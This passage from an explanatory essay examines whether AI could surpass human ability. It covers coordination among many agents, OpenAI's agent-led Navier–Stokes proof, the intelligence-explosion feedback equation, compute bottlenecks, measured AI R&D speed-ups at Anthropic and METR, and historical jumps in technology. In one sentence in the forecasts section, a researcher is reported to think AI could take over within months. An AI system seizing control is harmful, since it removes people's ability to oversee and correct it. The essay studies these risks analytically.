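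Kim and colleagues looked at what the agents did in those two cases. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used its limited rounds discussing unnecessary work. In finance, one agent could study a company's official filings while others studied regulatory news and the effects on its operations, and the coordinator then combined three useful reports.

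They also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results on cases it had not seen. If it's right, better models make teams less useful for the tasks people already give them. But there will always be harder tasks on which a single agent usually fails, such as unsolved research problems.

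Kim and colleagues tested whether it is better to divide a fixed number of reasoning rounds among several agents. But the owner of an AGI would have more compute every year and could add copies without taking compute from the existing ones. The results are therefore good evidence that coordination has overhead, but they don't show that extra copies are useless. The models tested are also old by now, the newest being GPT-5 and its contemporaries.

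*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examined larger teams of agents that built web applications. The title refers to a 1975 book by Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The number of tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight members, then rose again as coordination took up more of the work. But tokens measure cost rather than speed, and a customer in a hurry might willingly pay for an inefficient team of 50.

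Larger software projects have had mixed results. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". Genewein and colleagues cite a more successful project, in which AI translated the 500,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in less than two weeks. A translation is easier to divide because the old program already defines how the parts fit together, and programmers can check each new part against it.

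Better models may also learn to organise themselves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design groups of agents carefully, much as they build companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) now thinks this was wrong and that organising work is another skill AI can learn. He bases this on using the systems, not on a controlled test, but it points to a weakness in the older experiments. Kim and colleagues fixed each team's structure in advance, so a team had to divide the Minecraft task even when it made more sense for one agent to do it.

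### Shared mistakes and specialists

Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The effect on a group is easy to calculate when its members estimate a number, such as the cost of a bridge, and take the average. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the average of N estimates is as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a million copies are worth only five independent experts. Doubling the number of copies makes almost no difference, while bringing in a few models with different training could help a great deal.

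Shared mistakes also make it harder for the group to check itself, since a copy that reviews another copy's work may miss an error it would have made itself. The owner can reduce the problem by giving copies different information or telling them to try different methods. It is safer to check the work against something outside the group, such as an experiment or a program that verifies proofs.

Human groups get much of their variety from specialisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to hunt or farm for food. Specialisation also saves time, because nobody can learn medicine, law and engineering in one life. Copies of a general model gain less from it because they all have the same knowledge. In today's groups of AI agents, the "lawyer" and the "engineer" are often the same model with different instructions, and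 most of the benefit comes from working in parallel.

An owner could create genuine specialists by giving some copies months of practice in one field and then duplicating the best of them. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares the choice between adding identical agents and adding specialists to the growth of firms, which can hire more people for the same job or add new roles, and which eventually become less efficient as they get larger. The owner should weigh what one more agent would add against what it would cost. A tenth copy of the same generalist might add little to a team that lacks a good chemist.

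### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a far larger group of agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force. On September 1, staff set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. The agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Staff asked some groups to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite, so the agents did not all commit to the same guess.

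Nearly 100 agents also tried an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, and solved it in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Staff also replaced the model with a better-trained version partway through, and used OpenAI's Codex tool to pass each group's most useful ideas to others. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 found the proof. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

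The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. They sent one message for every 48,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short novel, so they did most of their thinking separately. If all 10,000 had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked for a total of 100 years. Ord's estimate implies that a single agent could have achieved the same result with less total work, because it would have avoided the inefficiencies of working in a group. Extending the estimate to 10,000 agents suggests that a single agent would have needed between ten months and six years. Even at ten months, using many agents would have saved a great deal of time, but this assumes that one agent can keep making progress for that long.

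OpenAI reported no comparison with a single agent or with thousands of agents that could not communicate, so we can't tell how much cooperation contributed to the group's success. If 10,000 agents had worked separately, one of them might have happened to solve the problem. The new model was also much stronger than its predecessor, and staff steered the search toward the most promising problem. Solving the easier problem took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total, which suggests that the model's quality mattered at least as much as the group's size.

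Staff had started the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI later connected the rumour to work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster on a related problem. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. So the run was not a clean test of what a group of agents can discover from public knowledge alone.

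A better experiment would test the same model on a set of unsolved problems of moderate difficulty, using the same total number of tokens in each of three arrangements: one agent, many isolated agents, and many agents that can communicate. If the isolated agents did as well as the communicating ones, the benefit of using many agents would come from repeated attempts. If communication helped more as the problems got harder, that would be good reason to expect a large group to solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

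Even that experiment would not quite reproduce a stall at human level, because OpenAI's model was already an exceptional mathematician. The run is evidence of what 10,000 exceptional mathematicians can do in four days, but much weaker evidence of what 10,000 copies of a system with ordinary ability could do.

### Whether to call the group a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define ASI so that a single ASI can consist of millions of instances. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to ASI. But Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large groups of agents will bring dramatic gains in capability.

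Suppose the human group has 30,000 experts who work for ten years, and an ASI has to do better in one year. Let the AI group have a million copies, each as good as one of the experts, and suppose both groups lose as much through coordination as Ord's agents do. The AI group has 33 times as many members and works about four times as many hours, so it would finish the work that can be divided among them roughly 20 to 50 times as fast. It needs only a tenfold advantage. On the sequential part, the longer hours alone would make it only about four times as fast, so each copy would also have to think roughly 2.4 times as fast as a person. That is a modest requirement for a computer, but faster thinking would not speed up experiments.

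The weak point is the assumption that each copy is as good as an expert. An AGI only has to match the median person, and a million people with median mathematical ability would probably not have found general relativity in a year. Genewein and colleagues also let the human side use whatever works best, whether a large team or the single most capable individual. A group of ordinary copies would therefore have to outdo both the most gifted person in each field and the largest organisation.

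Learning could close some of this gap. At 100 times human speed, a copy could complete ten years of study in about five weeks. The owner could let 1,000 copies study in different ways, then duplicate the one that learned most. This would work only if the system could learn from experience as well as people do, which current models can't. The stall would also have to be a limit on the system's starting ability and not on how far it could improve.

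If AI stalled at the level of leading experts, a group of copies could probably still reach ASI, at least on work that the group can divide and check. If it stalled at the median human level, its owner would have an immense workforce that could transform ordinary office work but might never produce the best ideas in a difficult field. Copies also share the original's uneven abilities, so if the original is bad at planning a ten-year project, a million copies will be bad at it too.

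## How AI that does AI research changes the pace

An AI company with many copies of an AGI would have a strong reason to use some of them for research on AI itself. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies, which can then look for still better algorithms. AI could pass human level without this loop, but the strength of the loop could determine whether this takes decades or months.

### The feedback equation

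*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a simple example. One AGI writes one research paper a month, and nobody adds any hardware. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AGIs. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires 18, two AGIs need three months for the second and four AGIs need four and a half months for the third. Progress slows down although the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling requires only three papers and the third four and a half, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

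Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The difference is whether they get harder faster than the workforce grows. Economists write this as an equation:

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort (for example, the number of researchers), and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the rate of progress of a fixed-size team halves each time A doubles.

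A better algorithm does not create more human researchers, so companies that rely on people have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, however, the number of copies rises in proportion to A, and E can be replaced by A:

growth rate of A = k · A^(λ − β)

The outcome now turns on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, which is an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, which is 2^(1 − r) when β = 1. At r = 0.7 that is about 23% longer, at r = 1 it is the same, and at r = 1.4 it is about 24% less. The differences add up quickly if the first doubling takes 30 days:

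| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 37 days | 69 days | 195 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 23 days | 10 days | 2.5 days | 3.9 months |

Even at r = 0.7, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 80-fold in the first year, compared with perhaps three- to tenfold a year today. That figure depends on the assumed 30-day start, but if it is right, a loop too weak to cause an explosion could still take AI far past human level.

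Forethought calculates that at r = 0.7 each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, rather than 23%, because it leaves out duplicated work. This amounts to setting λ at 1 and β at 1/0.7, or about 1.43. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so depends on the separate values of λ and β.

### Where the acceleration would end

At r = 1.4, the doubling times in the table would add up to about four months even if the doublings continued forever. Infinitely many doublings can't happen in four months, so progress would have to fall behind this schedule before then.

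One limit is how efficient software can become. Any given set of chips must have a best possible use, and near that point more research achieves nothing, so r falls to zero. If r starts at 1.4 and drops by 0.1 with every tenfold gain in efficiency, it reaches 1 after a 10,000-fold gain, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought sees no good reason why the limit should lie only slightly above the first systems that can automate AI research. Those systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. If the limit is close, though, even a high r would produce only a short burst of progress. Nobody knows how far away it is, and Davidson and Houlden treat that distance as a separate unknown in their model, alongside r and the initial speed-up.

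Another limit is how long each round of improvement takes. Many new ideas help only after developers have trained a model that uses them, and training a leading model can take months. But developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If they made training 30 times as efficient, they could use a factor of ten to train a larger model and the remaining factor of three to finish in a third of the time. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

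The delay also changes the shape of the curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that reaching infinity in a finite time is harder than economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. If each generation of AI took a month to build and had the square of its predecessor's ability on some scale, a score of 2 would rise to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 over four months. This is much faster than exponential growth, but the score would still be finite after any number of months. It could become infinite in a finite time only if the time per generation shrank toward zero. The distinction would probably matter little to people living through those four months, but it matters to anyone who uses the simple equation to predict dates.

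### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r from the history of human research. In the equation, if research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as effort. So r is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

Forethought collects several estimates made this way, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
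| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical formulas can be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The figure for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, but its range is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. It depends heavily on the measure of effort, in this case the number of researchers in the field. Efficiency doubled about every nine months, so an r of 1.4 implies that effort doubled about every 13 months. If effort actually doubled every eight months, perhaps because the count missed people at private companies, r would be 0.9 and the conclusion would reverse. The estimate in the last row is the roughest. It divides a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency by a 7% yearly rise in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, few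 of whom work on new algorithms.

The image recognition study also measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of copies depends on the compute needed to run one. The estimates also leave out much of modern AI's later training and most of its new abilities. Forethought allows for this by raising its estimate to between 1 and 4.

The most serious problem, by contrast, is a reason to lower the estimate of r. All of this progress took place while researchers were getting more hardware every year, which wouldn't be true in an explosion driven by software alone. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in language models to two ideas that help only at large scale. If that is right, the historical data make r look higher than it would be on fixed hardware. For this reason, Forethought lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and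 1 is near the middle of the final range on a multiplicative scale, so the evidence does not show whether a software explosion would happen.

Skeptics often cite the history of computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But r can stay well above 1 even as ideas become much harder to find. Over some four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the industry's research staff doubled a little over four times, which makes r about 5. Forethought reports similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips.

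Chips could not do their own research, so their progress never became explosive. If AI took over chip design as well as software research, the two feedback loops would reinforce each other, because more computing power per dollar also means more AI researchers. In the simplest equation with both loops, growth accelerates if the r for software and the r for hardware add up to more than 1, so even a weak software loop would be enough if the hardware loop made up the difference. The hardware loop is slow, though, since a company has to build factories and replace its chips before a better design gives it more computing power. It could have a decisive effect over a decade, but it would have little in the first few months.

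### Whether researchers can replace computing power

So far E has stood for researchers alone, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. A company with a million brilliant AI researchers and no more chips than before might have most of them waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for computing. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula:

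E = (γ · K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of thinking by people or AI, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1 − γ). The table shows how much research effort increases when L grows, K stays fixed and both have equal weight:

| Increase in thinking | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
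| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

If hardware is fixed and σ = 0.5, adding AI researchers can never more than double research effort. Any σ below 1 imposes some limit of this kind, so an explosion on fixed hardware would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the usual one, r > 1.

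In between, at σ = 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ). Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. At σ = 1 the weights in the formula equal the shares of spending, so 1 − γ, the weight on thinking, is 41%, and r would have to exceed about 2.4, which is above the top of Forethought's range.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If a company can easily replace one with the other, it should have moved its spending toward compute. Whitfill and Wu found a strong shift of this kind in 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This gives a σ of 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible.

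Their other model gives the opposite result. It assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current model, so each experiment gets more expensive as models grow, even though computing gets cheaper. The companies were therefore spending more on experiments while the price of each one rose, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

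Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute at every company. In the second model, this means that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which tends to push the estimate of σ toward zero. The first model avoids that problem but ignores the growing size of experiments, which is the basis of the objection.

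The dispute is therefore mostly about what experiments researchers need. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes and answers a passage in which Epoch AI concedes that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other. Epoch AI points out that such dependence is common elsewhere in the economy, and that a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute became the bottleneck.

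Forethought replies that researchers could learn more from the compute they have. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also find bugs before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

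The last of these replies doesn't work in Whitfill and Wu's second model. If an algorithm makes all training twice as efficient, the company can train a better model with the same chips, and an experiment near that model's size uses as many chips as before. Learning from small experiments is more promising. If researchers can predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand small experiments with the chips that one full-size experiment would use. But a skill that people already have gives only a fixed advantage. To keep an explosion going, AI would have to get steadily better at making these predictions, so that ever smaller experiments were enough.

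History provides some evidence against the strictest view, that thinking and computing power can hardly replace each other. Compute has grown much faster than research staff for over a decade. If the strictest view were right, the shortage of researchers should have made most of the new chips useless for research, and companies would have had little reason to keep buying them for that purpose. This evidence doesn't count against the version in which experiments have to keep growing, because bigger experiments would have used up the new chips.

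Whitfill adds that σ may change over time. An explosion could begin while thinking can still replace experiments, then die out when it no longer can. This seems more likely than either extreme, because the first million AI researchers would presumably find the easy improvements in experimental design, leaving fewer for the next million. The objection is about software progress on fixed hardware. While companies keep adding chips, AI progress would continue, though a compute bottleneck would limit how much it accelerates.

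### How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI companies already use AI for much of their research, so part of the feedback loop can be measured. Anthropic has published the most about this. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as they could without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

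Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. The improvement between models is striking, but the task is narrow, and people decided in advance what the goal was and how it would be scored. The starting code also left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

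Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge. It preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So Claude could be useful as a second opinion but a poor replacement for a good researcher's judgement.

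In one project, Claude ran the whole investigation into how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

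None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improves. In a survey published in May by the AI evaluator METR (2026), participants thought that AI tools made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can rise more than value because a researcher who can now make ten charts in the time one used to take may need only two of them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring progress directly. According to AP (2026), it found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. METR also reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

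The numbers get smaller as the measure gets closer to actual progress:

| Measure | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Speed-up of a small training program by Claude | 52 |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Output with AI, estimated by Anthropic's research staff | 4 |
| Speed of work in METR's survey | 3 |
| Value of work in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 |
| Pace of AI development at Anthropic, compared with a year earlier | about 2 |

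In the feedback equation, quadrupling research effort only doubles the pace of progress if λ is 0.5, which is one explanation of the gap. Bottlenecks are another. Anthropic reports that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it and have far more ideas than they can pursue. Some of the doubling may also come from compute rather than AI researchers, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. A single doubling of the pace is compatible with any value of r. Showing that r is above 1 would require the pace to keep rising without continued growth in chips and staff.

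In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking three things: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own figure for AI's share of the research. If that work used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest of the work.

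Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, answered that companies can delegate more and more tasks without making faster progress. Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are any better off, and the companies still need engineers. Narayanan expects something similar in research. Once people understand a task well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, but they still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. Level 5, the highest on Anthropic's scale of automation, was still at 0%.

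Narayanan also worries that research could produce more papers and fewer discoveries. Individual scientists have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed. If laboratories all use similar models, their ideas may become more alike, and it can take years for anyone to notice that the field has missed something important.

The comparison with software engineering is a good reason not to treat the share of AI-written code as a measure of progress. It is weaker as a forecast, because a better app does not help engineers build the next one in the way that a better model helps AI researchers. METR's assessment, published several weeks after Narayanan's reply, also suggests that delegation has sped up at least one company's progress. Narayanan's strongest point is that the human share of the work limits the speedup. By Amdahl's law, if people have to do 5% of the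 work, research can go at most 20 times as fast. A 20-fold speedup would be enormous, but it would not be an explosion unless AI kept taking over more of the remaining 5%.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but calculates from current data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If we read "strength" as r, where 1 is the break-even point, its current value is 0.1 to 0.2, well below Forethought's lowest estimate. Naam argues that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

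The value could be low today and high later. While people remain a bottleneck, better algorithms add only slightly to total research effort, so the loop should look weak until AI can do nearly all of the work. The equation with E proportional to A describes only what happens after that. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September. Epoch AI has found faster progress on three measures of capability, though these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The data on pretraining loss that OpenAI released in November point the same way. Naam does not claim certainty, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

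Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, list the data that would help. They think that benchmarks are not enough, because most cover programming and few cover choosing research ideas, and because a tool that does well on a test may still be awkward to use in real work. Their 14 indicators include:

- controlled trials that compare researchers working with and without AI;
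- records of how researchers spend their time;
- the number of researchers a company employs;
- how the company divides its compute between research, training and customers;
- the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff.

The last two would supply what Whitfill and Wu had to guess. With several years of figures from a few companies, economists could estimate σ much better. The list also covers oversight, such as how often AI makes important decisions and how many of its mistakes escape review. Companies have begun to publish some of this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that OpenAI reports measures similar to Anthropic's, but that neither company has said at what value it would slow down.

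### Forecasts of an explosion

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will do its own research and what would happen next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human involvement, according to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they learn poorly on the job, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

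By contrast, Naam expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, but sees no evidence that a sudden explosion is coming soon.

These forecasts are partly about different events. Clark's could come true even if r is 0.7. AI would then build its successors unaided, but each round would take longer than the last. So someone could accept Clark's 60% and still agree with Naam that no explosion is near.

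People who use AI in their own work expect steady gains in the short run rather than an explosion. Participants in METR's survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. But they were judging the tools' effect on their own jobs, which is little evidence about a system that could work without them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Todd adds that the strong results of Claude Mythos Preview might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't repeat every year.

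The economics writer Noah Smith published Naam's essay and is agnostic about its conclusion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the debate about AI safety should centre on an explosion. He had written in his introduction to Naam's essay that AI is improving so quickly that by 2040 it will look "godlike" with or without one. The equation supports part of this, because with r below 1 and hardware still growing, AI would keep improving past human level, and people would have more time to notice and respond.

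## Whether capability has risen smoothly or in jumps

Another jump after AGI would not be very surprising if AI progress has already come in jumps, but if progress has been smooth, anyone who expects a jump has to explain what will change. To decide which is true, we need a rule for telling a jump from progress that is merely fast.

### Two tests of continuity

One rule is to ask how many years early an advance arrived. AI Impacts, in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), compares each new record with the trend before it. If a quantity had been rising by r a year, and then went from x₀ to x₁ in t years, the size of the jump in years is

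D = (x₁ − x₀)/r − t

Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 units five years ago, and is now 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the advance came 95 years early. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the quantity. AI Impacts counts jumps of more than ten years and calls those of at least a century "large". It calls a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to rule out an ordinary continuation.

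Ten years of progress in a single jump is a very demanding standard for AI. METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task they complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. From 2019 to early 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months. Ten years at that pace would multiply it by roughly 145,000, so to meet the standard, a single model would have had to raise the horizon from one hour to about 70 years of full-time work. A jump worth only three years of progress would multiply the horizon by 35, which would be enough to catch people unprepared. It therefore makes sense to look for much smaller jumps in AI than in shipbuilding.

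Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic effects in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Progress counts as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. A jump straight from 3% to 100% growth would fail the test, but successive doublings that took eight, four, two and one years would pass, even though that growth is hyperbolic and most people would call it an explosion.

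Economists can apply Christiano's test only after output has grown at an unprecedented rate, and output can lag well behind what AI can do. The years-early measure is more useful for judging AI so far.

### How often past technologies jumped

In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 12 (32%) contained a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps, and each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons, for example, increased explosive energy per unit weight by about 7,000 years of earlier progress.

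AI's own history contributed nothing to this group. The ratings of the best chess programs had no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. Nor did image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main competition and convinced many researchers that such networks worked. (AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with.)

AI Impacts describes the 32% as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump, since it mostly looked at cases that seemed likely to contain a jump. The forecast for AI also depends on whether jumps are counted per year or per data point. On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would mean a 1% chance in a decade. But such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points, which would mean a 76% chance of at least one if AI developers set ten records a year for a decade.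 The lower figure is probably closer, since records that come every few weeks usually differ by little, but the gap between the two forecasts makes the base rate a weak guide.

The kind of measure matters more than the overall average. AI Impacts separated single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its job, such as the cotton one person can clean in a day:

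| Kind of measure | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature of a product | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| How well a product does its job | 6 | 2 | 0 |

These are small numbers, but the pattern makes sense, because a builder who cares about only one feature can push it very far at the expense of everything else. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Most AI benchmarks are closer to features than to measures of usefulness, so we should expect jumps on benchmarks more often than in the work AI can do for people.

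The result also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Similarly, an AI model that looks far ahead of an exponential trend may fit a trend whose growth rate was already rising.

Some advances changed the pace of progress more than the level. After the printing press, book production in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. After the discovery of a new superconductor in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. In the long run, a change in pace can matter more than a jump, but confirming it takes several more data points.

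In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts puts the default chance of a large jump in any one technology quite low. It finds the arguments that AGI is a special case unconvincing, "but not decisively so". That seems about right as a starting point, but the data on AI itself should carry more weight.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. On three-digit arithmetic, for instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in training compute, then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. If general ability worked like this, a slightly larger model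 might be able to do things that its predecessor had shown no sign of in tests.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all 20 are right. The chance of success is p²⁰:

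| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

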